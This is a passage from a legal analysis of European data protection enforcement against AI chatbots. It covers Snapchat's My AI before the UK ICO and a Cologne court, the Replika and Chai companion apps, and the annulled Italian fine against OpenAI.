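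Supervision seems much weaker when it only produces a clearer notice, as with Etsy's chatbot. Supervision and formal inquiries can apply to the same kind of processing. The authority discussed model training with Meta and LinkedIn, but opened a formal inquiry into X over the posts used to train its Grok models. That inquiry covers lawfulness, purpose limitation and transparency, and can end in a binding order or a fine.

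## Snapchat's My AI: risk assessment and advertising defaults

Snapchat is an app for exchanging messages, photos and short videos, open to anyone aged 13 or over. In February 2023 its owner, Snap Inc., added My AI, a chatbot built on the OpenAI technology behind ChatGPT. Paying subscribers got it on 27 February and all other UK users on 19 April. While only subscribers had access, about 35.5 per cent of My AI's daily UK users were aged 13 to 17, according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), a ruling by the UK's data protection regulator. In April, teenagers made up about 13 per cent of its monthly users.

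Snap told the regulator that when a user messages My AI, OpenAI receives the message along with some of the user's earlier queries, whether their stated age is between 13 and 17, their city if they share their location, and Snap's instructions for the model. Snap checks the reply against a list of terms before showing it. It also stores summaries of past conversations so that My AI can "remember" facts about the user.

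Snap uses the same messages for advertising. It runs its own model over each query to detect whether the user may want to buy something. If so, it sends Microsoft the query, the user's age group, a unique ID and other metadata, and Microsoft generates an advertisement that appears within My AI's reply. Suppose Ines asks My AI which running shoes suit someone with multiple sclerosis. Her question shows that she wants to buy something, so by Snap's description Microsoft would receive it, including the health data it contains.

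### The UK inquiry into the impact assessment

My AI launched without the kind of prior check that the Irish authority offers. In March 2023, Snap asked the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda. They met on 20 April, the day after the general release. When the ICO asked for the impact assessment, Snap called it a "live document" and declined to share it for the time being. After a formal demand, Snap handed over four versions, the earliest dated three days before the launch to subscribers.

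The inquiry that followed in June 2023 took place under the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Articles 35 and 36 of the UK GDPR impose much the same duties as the EU text, but a decision under the UK version does not bind authorities or courts in the EU.

On 6 October 2023 the regulator issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which set out provisional findings and gave Snap a chance to answer them. It found fault with all four parts of the assessment that Article 35 requires:

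- Snap had not systematically described what it did with the data.
- It had not considered how generative AI changed the data it received and the way it used them, and so whether the processing was necessary and proportionate.
- It had not properly assessed the risks of targeting 13- to 17-year-olds with marketing, of processing special category data on a large scale, or of users failing to understand what a new technology did with their data.
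- It had not identified measures to deal with these risks.

Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*, a law firm's account of the case, describes the risk assessment in the four versions as a cursory table. The regulator proposed to bar Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap had produced a revised assessment and the regulator had confirmed in writing that it complied.

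Snap submitted a fifth version of the assessment on 22 November, less than seven weeks after the notice. By then, subscribers had been using the chatbot for almost nine months. In this version, Snap described the processing in much more detail and considered how a generative chatbot might change the amount and nature of the sensitive data that users share. It also assessed the risks to teenagers specifically and explained how far each protective measure would reduce the risk it addressed. On 21 May 2024 the regulator concluded that this version met the requirements of Article 35 and closed the case without an enforcement notice.

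In its notice, the regulator had also accused Snap of failing to consult it under Article 36. The first four versions of the risk assessment, two of them dated after the general release, recorded that a high risk remained for users aged 13 to 17. Snap replied, with a signed witness statement, that it had entered this conclusion by mistake, and the regulator accepted the explanation. But a mistake about the risk to children had stayed in the document through four versions, which suggests that nobody was using the assessment to make decisions about the product.

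Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons attributed the outcome to Snap's engagement with the regulator. The prospect of having to switch off My AI in the UK presumably contributed too. The regulator examined only Snap's compliance with Articles 35 and 36 and made no findings on whether the company had a legal basis for using conversations in advertising.

### The German lawsuit and its three orders

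The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, took up that question. It sent Snap a formal warning letter on 24 October 2023 and in March 2024 sued Snap Group Limited, the London subsidiary that provides Snapchat to users in Germany. German law allows associations such as vzbv to seek injunctions in their own name, so the case needed no individual plaintiff or regulator.

The Cologne Regional Court (Landgericht Köln) upheld the claim in full on 17 September 2026. Its judgment, *33 O 120/24* (2026), published on vzbv's website, prohibits three practices and ties each to a screenshot.

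| What Snap must not do | Screen in the exhibit | Rules behind the order |
|---|---|---|
| Use personal data collected through My AI for advertising without a legal basis | Pop-up shown before the first use of My AI | GDPR, Articles 5, 6 and 9 |
| Obtain consent to advertising use through pre-ticked boxes | Advertising preferences | GDPR rules on consent |
| Preselect alcohol and gambling as advertising topics in minors' accounts, with a note that users can switch them off to see fewer such ads | Interests menu | German law on youth media protection and gambling |

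The pop-up appears once, and users must confirm it before they can chat. According to the pop-up, My AI keeps the conversation unless users delete it, and may use what they enter to improve Snap Inc.'s products and personalise their experience, including advertisements.

### Why Snap had no legal basis

Snap Group's first defence was that only its American parent, Snap Inc., collected data. The court held Snap Group at least jointly responsible because its own terms of service gave it extensive rights to use what users provide, according to de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026), a detailed analysis on a German data protection blog. The UK regulator, by contrast, had treated Snap Inc. as the sole controller for My AI.

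Snap also argued that it used only non-sensitive data and that its advertising was merely contextual, meaning based on the content of the conversation. It advised people not to share sensitive information and did not want to collect any. Snap argued that users who shared it anyway were imposing it on the company.

The judges found no support for this argument in the wording of Article 9 or in the case law of the EU Court of Justice. They held that Article 9 applies whether or not a company intends to process sensitive data, and that Snap had indirectly admitted to processing such data by complaining that users imposed it on the company. They pointed to Snap's statement that it used the text of queries to decide whether to show an advertisement in My AI and which one.

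The design of the product also counted against Snap. My AI greets new users with an invitation to ask it all sorts of questions, which the court regarded as encouragement to share personal information. Snap's advice against doing so was on a subpage of its "Privacy and Safety Hub". The court, quoted by Föhlisch in *LG Köln*, called this a non-binding recommendation that most users would probably never see. The judges thought users as young as 13 were even more likely to confide in the chatbot because they are less aware of the dangers than adults. A warning directly above the text box, like the one suggested for the shoe shop, would have been harder to miss, but the court's point that advice is not a prohibition would still apply.

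Once Article 9 applied, Snap needed one of its exceptions. Snap did not claim to have explicit consent, and the court found no other exception that applied. Snap also could not rely on the ordinary legal bases in Article 6. Relying on the EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment against Meta, the court held that Article 9 takes precedence even when a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together. A company that runs every message through its advertising system will therefore find it hard to defend its processing of the non-sensitive ones separately.

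The judges nevertheless examined Article 6 as an alternative. They held that pressing "ok" on the pop-up was not consent. Snap could not rely on legitimate interest either, because it had not told users, when it collected their data, which interest it was pursuing. The EU Court of Justice has treated providing this information as a condition for relying on that basis. The judges also doubted that the balance of interests would have favoured Snap even without that omission, given how young many of its users are.

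The German federal data protection commissioner and the commissioner for North Rhine-Westphalia, the state where Cologne is located, had each sent the court a written statement. The judges adopted reasoning from both, according to *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* (Rijo, 2026). Four days before the ruling, Snap filed a further submission citing guidance from the European Data Protection Board. The court had not authorised this submission. It disregarded the new facts in it and did not reopen the hearing.

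### Sensitive data nobody asked for

The reasoning on imposed data matters to many companies that have no interest in advertising, because job applicants mention disabilities in cover letters and customers describe illnesses in contact forms. If Article 9 applies regardless of how companies receive such information, the shoe shop needs an exception for Ines's remark about multiple sclerosis from the moment she sends it.

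Sebastian Laoutoumai, a lawyer, argues in Löffel Abrar's *Art. 9 DSGVO und KI-Chatbots* that the court may have read too much into the Meta judgment. He thinks the EU Court of Justice decided when data count as sensitive, which does not depend on the company's intentions, but not necessarily when a company collects such data. Intention or some deliberate act may matter for collection, and he considers a company responsible for data imposed on it only once it knowingly uses them. He cites an older report by the data protection authority of Saarland, another German state, which took a similar view of the duty to inform people about data collection.

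The distinction would help the shoe shop if it found Ines's remark and deleted it. It probably would not have helped Snap, which said it used the text of queries to select advertisements. The Cologne judges could perhaps have reached the same result on that narrower ground. It is still unclear how far Article 9 extends to a customer-service chatbot that only answers the question and then deletes the chat, and a regional court's ruling does not settle this for other courts.

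### Ticked boxes and advertising topics for teenagers

Snapchat's advertising preferences offered three options: advertising based on audience groups, advertising based on other activities, and third-party advertising networks. Snap ticked all three by default, and users could untick them.

Snap described the boxes as a way to object under Article 21. A setting that is already on can make sense where users only have a right to object, but not where the company needs their consent first, because a teenager who never opens the advertising menu has not expressed a view about it. The court held that Snap's ticked boxes did not produce valid consent, which is consistent with Recital 32 of the GDPR, which expressly rules out pre-ticked boxes.

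The third order concerns a list of interests further down in the settings, below which Snap had preselected three more topics: politics, alcohol and gambling. Snap explained in the accompanying text that users could deactivate the settings to see fewer advertisements on these topics. Minors' accounts had the same preselection, which the court prohibited for alcohol and gambling. Politics was not part of the claim. vzbv relied here on two treaties between the German states, one on youth media protection and one on gambling, so a company could have a valid legal basis under the GDPR and still lose on this point. Such a default also fits poorly with Article 25(2).

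### Penalties, scope and a possible appeal

If Snap violates an order, the court can impose a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach, or detention of up to six months for members of its board. These penalties apply only to future breaches, and Snap has not been fined for its past conduct. It owes vzbv €242.99 plus interest for the warning letter and must pay the costs of the case. vzbv can enforce the orders before the judgment is final if it provides €20,000 as security.

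Each prohibition applies to conduct "as depicted" in the relevant screenshot. German courts usually extend such orders to conduct that is the same in substance, so Snap could not avoid them by changing a colour or rephrasing a sentence. A separate, unticked request for explicit consent to advertising would be a different practice, and the parties would probably need new proceedings if they disagreed about its legality. The first order also does not cover the other purpose named in the pop-up, improving Snap's products, so it does not decide whether a company may train AI on sensitive conversations.

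The judgment does not require Snap to delete data it has already used. A German user could request erasure under Article 17(1)(d), on the ground that Snap processed the data unlawfully, and cite the Cologne court's reasoning. Snap could still dispute that reasoning in an individual case.

The judgment was not yet final on 16 October 2026 (Hesse, 2026, *Landgericht Köln*). An appeal would go to Cologne's Higher Regional Court, and German procedure allows one month from service of the full written judgment to file it. Rijo notes that the documents vzbv had published by late September did not show whether Snap had appealed.

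### A document in London, screens in Cologne

The UK regulator examined whether Snap's written risk assessment described its processing, considered the risks and set out suitable measures. An improved version was enough for the regulator to close the case. The decision includes the pop-up as an annex, but the regulator did not rule on whether confirming it entitled Snap to use a teenager's messages for advertising.

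The Cologne court examined what users saw and what Snap then did with their messages. A more thorough impact assessment would not have remedied the missing consent or a pre-ticked box. To comply with the orders, Snap must change the screens and the practices behind them, or stop using the data for advertising. This route was also slower, taking almost three years from vzbv's warning letter to the judgment, whereas the UK regulator had Snap's revised assessment five months after opening its inquiry.

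## Companion chatbots: Replika in Italy and the Belgian order on sensitive conversations

Snap advised users to keep sensitive information out of My AI, which is one feature of a messaging app, but companion chatbots are made for personal conversation. They act as a friend, romantic partner or therapist, and users come back to the same character day after day. In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, Pierre Dewitte quotes slogans that described Replika as "always here to listen and talk" and Character.ai's chatbots as ones that "hear you, understand you, and remember you".

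People confide in a companion chatbot because it is available at any hour and remembers earlier conversations, and because no friend or colleague will hear what they say. Someone who starts by talking about loneliness may soon mention therapy or medication. Romantic role-play reveals sexual preferences, and a conversation about a death in the family may turn to faith. All of this falls under Article 9. A companion app that asked users not to discuss their health would lose much of what they come for. Dewitte adds that these companies often earn money from emotional engagement, which gives them a reason to encourage such disclosures.

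*When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend* (2026), by SOMI, a campaign group in dispute with Snap, reports a Dutch survey of about 1,100 people aged 16 to 34. It found that 51 per cent of those who used AI sometimes shared personal information with a chatbot, and about 23 per cent sometimes told it more than they told the person closest to them. The figures are for chatbots in general, so they may understate what people tell a companion chatbot.

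### Italy's block and fine

On 2 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, provisionally blocked Replika, a chatbot from the American company Luka, in Italy. Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023) quote the main findings in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*. In tests, Replika had given replies that were completely inappropriate for children. Users needed to supply only a name, an email address and a gender to open an account. The privacy notice contained so little information that the authority could hardly determine the legal basis for each use of the data. Luka could not rely on a contract with its younger users either, because children generally cannot enter into contracts under Italian law.

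Users who cannot tell which legal basis applies do not know whether to withdraw consent or to object before asking for erasure.

In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million, announcing the decision in a notice that the news site PogoWasRight republished. The authority found that on the day of the block Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing Replika users' data, and that its privacy notice was inadequate in several respects. Luka also had no way to check users' ages at the time. It later introduced an age check, but the authority's technical tests found that the check still had defects.

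Luka maintained that it did not count minors among its potential users, and the app stores restricted Replika to people over 17. This is a weak defence if nobody enforces the restriction, and a company that formally excludes children has less reason to make its replies safe for them. After the block, Luka stopped erotic role-play for a time, but Dewitte reports that it later brought the feature back for paying subscribers.

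The fine does not settle whether Luka could lawfully train its model on users' conversations. The Garante left the legal bases for processing data throughout the AI system's life to separate proceedings, and it asked Luka about its risk assessment, the kinds of personal data used in training and any anonymisation. Luka could challenge the fine in court, and an Italian court has annulled the same authority's fine against OpenAI, so the findings against Replika may not stand.

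### Checking a user's age

A user's age matters for the legal basis as well as for the content of the replies. When an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent, Article 8 requires a parent to give or authorise that consent if the child is under 16. Member states may lower the limit to 13, and Italy has set it at 14. The company must make reasonable efforts, taking account of the available technology, to verify that a parent gave or authorised the consent, which is hard to do if it does not know which users are children.

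The simplest age check asks users for their date of birth. A 13-year-old who is refused can go back and enter an earlier year. The app can make this harder by remembering the refusal for a while, although the child may get round this by using a new email address or another phone.

Checking an identity document works better, but the company would then hold the user's legal name alongside conversations about her sex life, which makes a data theft far more damaging. Software that estimates age from a selfie does not need the user's legal name, but it uses a photograph of the face and makes mistakes with people close to the age limit. A company could instead have a separate firm check the document and report only whether the user is over 18. This fits data minimisation best if the checking firm deletes the document and does not record which app the user wanted to join. A child with access to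 a parent's phone may still get through.

Users sometimes state their age in the conversation. Software could look for such statements and stop the chat or change its tone, but it would have to scan everyone's messages. This seems a modest addition for a service that already processes every message to answer it, as long as the company uses the result only to protect children.

### The complaint against Chai

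Chai is an app on which users build their own chatbots. On 15 April 2023, Dewitte and Mieke De Ketelaere complained to the Belgian data protection authority about the app's American owner, Chai Research. They argued that the Belgian authority could act alone because the company had no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority.

A Chai user gives a chatbot a name, a welcome message, a "memory" of how it should behave towards her, and a sample dialogue or scene, and can then publish it for others. Chai ranked the most popular chatbots by engagement and average conversation length, so amateur developers who wanted a high rank had good reason to keep people talking. Dewitte reports choosing Chai over its competitors because the company had passed part of the work of making the chatbots safe to outside developers while rewarding them for engagement.

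The complaint finds serious gaps in the privacy policy. The policy listed several legal bases without saying which applied to which purpose, and it gave no specific retention period. It described device information, such as identifiers and the phone's model, at length, but did not mention that Chai processed the content of conversations. It used the word "may" 68 times.

The complainants describe much the same problem with age checks as the Garante found with Replika. The app stores restricted Chai to people over 17, but the app did not verify this when a user installed or first opened it. When a conversation turned sexual, users only had to switch on a setting to confirm that they were adults. In one test, the user claimed to be 13, and the chatbot did not seem to change its behaviour. In 2022, a co-founder told a newspaper that the app had about 100,000 users a day, mostly teenagers, and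 handled 300 million messages a month.

It was also unclear who was responsible for users' data. Chai used GPT-J 6B, a language model from the research group EleutherAI. According to the complaint, EleutherAI could be Chai's processor, a joint controller, or a separate controller for improving its own model. All three readings assume that EleutherAI received the conversations. But anyone can download GPT-J, and if Chai ran it on its own servers, EleutherAI would have had no role in processing users' messages.

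Chai's developers said they had "worked around the clock" to direct users to a suicide prevention line after certain messages. Dewitte quotes a founder admitting on Reddit that the small team had not thought about privacy while building the product. Article 25 requires controllers to consider privacy at that stage, regardless of team size.

### The Belgian order of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 the Belgian authority, the Autorité de protection des données (APD), published a decision on an app for creating personalised chatbots. Its press release, *L'APD ordonne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* (2026), does not name the app. The description would fit Chai, and this case also involved more than one complainant. The APD's *Rapport annuel 2025* also mentions an American company with a conversational app built on language models. The authority's inspectors persuaded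 the company to change its privacy practices and appoint a representative in the EU. But neither document names Chai or refers to the 2023 complaint, and other services also let users design chatbots. It is safer to treat the complaint and the order as separate cases until the authority or the company confirms a link.

The complainants said the company had no valid legal basis for using personal data to train and run its chatbots. The authority divided the conversations into "normal" data and special category data and reached a different result for each.

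For the normal data, it accepted legitimate interest as the basis for training. The company had a real interest in making its chatbots' answers more coherent and relevant, and it needed the conversations for that. Users could reasonably expect this use, and the company had several safeguards in place. The French regulator, the CNIL, also lists improving a product's performance among the interests that can be legitimate. The EDPB (2025), in its opinion on AI models, likewise treats legitimate interest as a possible basis for developing a model, if the controller can show that it is appropriate.

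To train on special category data, the company needed the users' explicit consent, which it did not have. Legitimate interest is not enough for such data.

The authority also found that the company had not told users clearly enough how it used either kind of data to run and train its chatbots. The company corrected its privacy policy for the normal data during the proceedings. Given the earlier lack of clarity, the finding on legitimate interest is somewhat surprising. The Cologne court rejected legitimate interest in the Snapchat case because Snap had not told users what that interest was. It is also hard to see why users should have expected a use that the company had explained poorly. Most people may now know that AI companies learn from conversations, but they probably think about it less when telling a companion about their marriage than when asking for a recipe.

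Because the company had already made improvements, the authority issued a reprimand and ordered it to correct its training on special category data and the information it gives users about that training. After four months, the company must pay €1,000 a day for each breach it has not corrected, up to €2,000 a day. At the maximum rate, the penalties would take 2,500 days, almost seven years, to equal Luka's fine. A large company could treat this as a running cost, though the authority would still have other powers if the company ignored the order.

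The parties have 30 days to appeal to the Market Court in Brussels. In 2025, the court ruled on 25 appeals against the authority's decisions and annulled 13 decisions in whole or in part, according to act legal's *Belgian DPA annual report 2025*.

### Sorting the messages

A company can benefit from the Belgian division only if it knows which category each message belongs to. The authority counts data as special if they concern health, sexual orientation or religious belief, or if someone could infer such information from them.

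| Message to a companion chatbot | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me a joke about cats" | Ordinary | Reveals nothing listed in Article 9 |
| "My doctor has doubled my dose" | Special | Health |
| "I have stopped going to Mass" | Special | Religious belief |
| "I am a vampire and I am dying of thirst" | Ordinary, if it is role-play | Describes a character, not the user |
| "I can't get out of bed since my divorce" | Disputed | May describe grief, tiredness or depression |

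Suppose Ines writes the last of these messages. Her divorce is not special category data. Her remark about not getting out of bed may be a figure of speech for a few bad mornings, or it may describe a symptom of depression. If she told the chatbot a month ago that she has multiple sclerosis, it may describe a symptom of that disease. If a man writes the same sentence and adds that his husband has kept the flat, the message also reveals his sexual orientation.

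Ines's message contains no medical term, so a list of forbidden words would not catch it. A classifier trained to estimate how likely a text is to be sensitive has a better chance, especially if it can read the surrounding conversation. Its developers still have to choose a threshold. If 5 per cent of a million messages are sensitive, a classifier that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the ordinary ones leaves 2,500 sensitive messages in the training set and removes 95,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting that catches 99 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent leaves only 500 sensitive messages but removes 285,000 harmless ones. At the volume Chai's co-founder described, 300 million messages a month, the first setting would miss 750,000 sensitive messages monthly.

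The harmless messages that a strict filter removes will tend to be the sad and intimate ones, which a companion chatbot most needs to handle well. A model trained on the remaining messages may become good at light conversation but clumsy with someone who has just got divorced.

Sorting also raises a legal problem, because the classifier has to read Ines's message to decide whether it is sensitive, and reading it counts as processing. Article 9 has no exception for processing health data only to delete them. A regulator would be unlikely to punish a company for a filter that protects users, but the company will need explicit consent before the filter runs anyway, because its chatbot also processes the message when it answers.

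Some companies may be unable to separate Article 9 data from other data. In a complaint against Meta, the privacy organisation noyb alleges that Meta itself says it cannot do this properly. That is an opponent's account of Meta's position, and Meta's data is much larger and more varied than one app's chats. Still, if a company of Meta's size has this problem, the developer of a small companion app is unlikely to find it easy.

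### If the company cannot separate them

The strict view is based on the EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment against Meta, on which the Cologne court relied. Where a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition in Article 9 covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. In an unsorted chat log, Ines's sentence about her divorce, if it counts as health data, would therefore bring the joke about cats under Article 9 as well. The company could then not rely on the legitimate interest that the Belgian authority accepted for ordinary messages.

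A good factual argument supports this view for companion apps. Ines might write on Monday that she slept until noon, on Wednesday that she has not eaten, and on Friday that she no longer answers the phone. A classifier that reads one message at a time could miss all three, but together they suggest depression. Pfitzer (2026), in *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*, concludes from the Snapchat ruling that sensitive data in a chatbot are not a mere by-product. This applies even more to an app presented as a friend.

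According to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq, the EU Court has also required companies to sort data in advance, ruling that a platform must identify sensitive data in online advertisements before publishing them. The comparison with companion chatbots is limited, because an advertisement is a short text meant for the public, while a companion's log may contain thousands of private messages.

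Defenders of the Belgian division can reply that a chat log arrives one message at a time, so a company can separate the items, even if imperfectly, whereas the Court was concerned with data that nobody could separate. If every missed message put the entire log under Article 9, a company that filtered carefully would be no better off than one that did not filter, and would have little reason to try. Inference also has sensible limits. Someone who asks about marathon training is probably healthy, and if that were enough, almost every conversation would count as sensitive. As the lawyer Laoutoumai argued about Snapchat, it may matter whether a company deliberately uses the sensitive content or merely receives it.

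The defenders have the stronger argument about general assistants, where most requests are about recipes and spreadsheets and a filter can leave out the rest with little loss. The strict view seems more convincing for companion apps, because so much of the log is personal and the meaning depends on the sequence of messages. A company that runs a companion app would be unwise to rely on a filter alone.

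The company could ask every user for explicit consent to training, separately from the consent it needs for the chat itself, and train only on the conversations of those who agree. The chat must work equally well for those who refuse, or the consent is not free. This removes most of the sorting, since the consent can cover both kinds of data. However, many people will refuse, and those who accept may not be typical. The company could add dialogues that it pays people to write. Removing names from the remaining logs does not easily solve the problem because, as the Belgian inspectors point out in the authority's annual report for 2025, calling data anonymised does not show that they are outside the GDPR.

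Even a user's explicit consent does not cover the other people she mentions. If Ines agrees to let her conversations be used for training and then tells her companion that her former husband drank and was in treatment for it, the log contains health data about a man who has never used the app.

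## ChatGPT: the annulled Italian fine and the complaints about false statements

ChatGPT also handles data about people who have never used it, because OpenAI trained the model behind it mainly on text from the public internet. OpenAI told Italy's Garante that more than 99 per cent of its initial training data came from public sources. The company said it could not leave out all personal information in advance, because the model needed such information to learn how language works and to answer questions.

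When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it had no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so the Garante could act against it in Italy.

### The data breach and the temporary block

On 20 March 2023 a bug in an open-source software library showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and alerted the users it might have affected, 440 of them in Italy, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine.

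Ten days after the breach, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Besides the breach, the Garante was concerned that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training on it. It was also concerned that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI offered the service only to people above that age.

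On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban, subject to nine conditions. OpenAI had to inform users and non-users about the training, stop relying on a contract as the legal basis for that training, check ages and run an information campaign. It also had to give people online tools to object to the use of their data and to have false information about them corrected. If correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had to erase the data.

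OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. It had added a form for objections and erasure requests, and another that let users keep their conversations out of training. New users had to enter a date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had consented. OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal basis for training. People could request corrections by email or through the erasure form, but OpenAI said it was still researching how to deal with these requests.

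In September 2023 OpenAI also announced that the outside firm Yoti would verify ages in Italy. Yoti estimates a user's age from a selfie or checks a document, and tells OpenAI only the result and a session number. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the ban led within weeks to changes in a product that hundreds of millions of people used. The later annulment of the fine did not reverse those changes.

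### The decision of 2 November 2024

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) puts this at 1.58 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover for 2023. Using a power it had never used before, the Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, explaining how ChatGPT collects data and how people can object to its use or have it corrected or deleted. The Garante said in *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024) that it had taken OpenAI's cooperation into account when setting the fine.

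| GDPR articles | What the Garante alleged | OpenAI's defence or later change |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | OpenAI did not report the March 2023 breach to the Garante | It told the Irish authority within 72 hours and assumed that the others would hear of it |
| 5(2) and 6 | It could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it began | ChatGPT was a research preview, and the GDPR applied only once people in the EU took it up |
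| 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | Its privacy policy was in English only, hard to find, and silent on training with non-users' data | It had described its training data in research papers and articles since 2019 |
| 24 and 25(1) | It let people register without any age check | It added a date-of-birth check in April 2023 and Yoti's checks later |
| 83(5)(e) | It ran a brief information campaign in 2023 without agreeing the content with the Garante | It called the criticism a misunderstanding |

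The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had settled on a legal basis in time, but it did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training a chatbot on public text. OpenAI's own dates make the finding hard to dispute if the GDPR applied from the launch, because the company began documenting its assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February.

The Garante passed two matters to Ireland because it considered them ongoing: whether legitimate interest was a valid legal basis, and whether ChatGPT's false statements breached the principle of accuracy. Other chatbot providers would have learned most from a ruling on these.

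### The annulment in Rome

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 21 March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which it did in May. The appeal had already suspended the campaign automatically. On 18 March 2026 a single judge annulled the whole decision.

The judge examined only the first ground, jurisdiction, so she did not rule on whether OpenAI had committed any of the infringements or whether the fine was too high. Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), a notice from OpenAI's lawyers, correctly describes the result as a victory, but no court has found that OpenAI complied with the GDPR.

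The outcome of the case depended on the timing of events. OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU, which made the Commission the lead authority. The Garante imposed its fine more than eight months after that recognition.

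The Garante argued that it remained responsible for infringements that had ended before 15 February 2024 and had to send Ireland only those still continuing. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which pending proceedings move to the new lead authority if a company creates its main establishment in the EU before a regulator has reached a final decision. The judge treated the opinion as an authoritative guide, although it is not binding law.

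One sentence in the opinion describes the problem as concerning "mainly" continuing infringements, which seemed to help the Garante. The judge took "mainly" to describe the usual case without excluding others, since a change of establishment is more likely during a long infringement. She added that a court would otherwise have to examine the merits, to find out whether an infringement had ended, before it could decide which regulator was competent to examine them.

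The Garante also argued that the law in force when an infringement occurs should govern it. The judge replied that the facts had changed, not the law. She noted that other national authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland after February 2024. In her view, the Garante had opened its case lawfully but should then have sent its file there too.

The ruling still lets regulators take urgent measures under Article 66, so they could impose a temporary block like the one in 2023 on a company with an Irish lead authority if the matter was urgent enough.

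### An appeal, and what Ireland has done

PPC Land noted in June 2026 that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione. As of early December, there is no public sign that it has. The Garante has taken the decision off its website and describes the removal as temporary.

There is also no public record of an Irish fine or order against OpenAI. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has reviewed OpenAI's products before launch, as it did with ChatGPT Agent, and has settled at least one complaint. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) concerns a person who complained to the Dutch authority in October 2023, after asking OpenAI for a copy of all personal data used to train its models.

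The Irish authority received the file in April 2024 and wrote to OpenAI that September. OpenAI supplied a copy of the data it held about the complainant. It explained that its training data are not indexed by person, so it can search for something specific, such as a verified email address, but cannot find every passage that mentions someone. It found no trace of the complainant's address. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training and not to train on content from the account.

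The complainant wrote in October 2024 that they were still dissatisfied. After OpenAI's second letter, the authority asked the complainant whether they wanted to continue, got no reply, and treated the complaint as withdrawn. The complainant did get an answer, which was more useful to them than a fine would have been. But the authority never decided whether searching for one email address satisfies the right of access, so others who ask OpenAI the same question have no ruling to cite.

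### Does the lead authority system protect AI companies?

Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the judge explained why Italy had lost the power to act, but never showed that Ireland had gained it over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any Irish establishment. The deadline for reporting the March 2023 breach, for example, passed before OpenAI had registered its Irish subsidiary. If Ireland has no power over such conduct either, nobody can penalise it.

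They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company without an establishment in the EU, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. Under the Rome ruling, DeepSeek could open a recognised subsidiary a month before the first fine, and every authority with a pending case would lose the case it had built.

*Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, defends the annulment. The firm argues that everyone can objectively test whether a regulator has reached a final decision, while lawyers can dispute for years whether an infringement is continuing. It adds that without a lead authority, a company may face parallel proceedings in every member state, with different outcomes. The firm expects Ireland to take over the allegations, so that the file "merely changes hands".

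That last point is the weakest part of the defence. A lead authority supervises cross-border processing, which the GDPR defines as processing in the context of an establishment's activities in the EU. OpenAI had no EU establishment in November 2022. In its opinion, the EDPB plainly assumes that the new lead authority can continue the case, but an opinion cannot give it a power that the regulation does not. Christakis and Monga want the EU Court of Justice to settle the question, since only a ruling from that court would bind both Dublin and Rome.

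A second dispute is about whether Ireland's regulator is too lenient. PPC Land (2026) reports that, according to noyb, Ireland had collected only 0.6 per cent of its fines against large companies by September 2025. This is weaker evidence of leniency than it seems, because companies are contesting billions of euros of these fines in court. The WhatsApp case of 2021 is better evidence, since other national authorities objected to Ireland's draft decision and the EDPB required a higher fine. Critics can cite the case as a sign of leniency, although defenders can answer that the system corrects it. However, that correction is only possible once the lead authority has produced a draft decision, and Ireland has not published one in OpenAI's case.

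Defenders can point to interventions without fines. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that Ireland's data protection regulator got Meta to pause AI training on public posts for almost a year from June 2024, and that it went to the High Court in August 2024 to stop X from using Europeans' posts for its Grok chatbot. X gave up that use permanently. These results came faster than the Italian fine and have lasted longer.

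### A wrong birth date and an invented murder

noyb's complaints concern the issue that Italy sent to Ireland, accuracy. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. OpenAI answered that it could block information about him, but could not correct the date alone.

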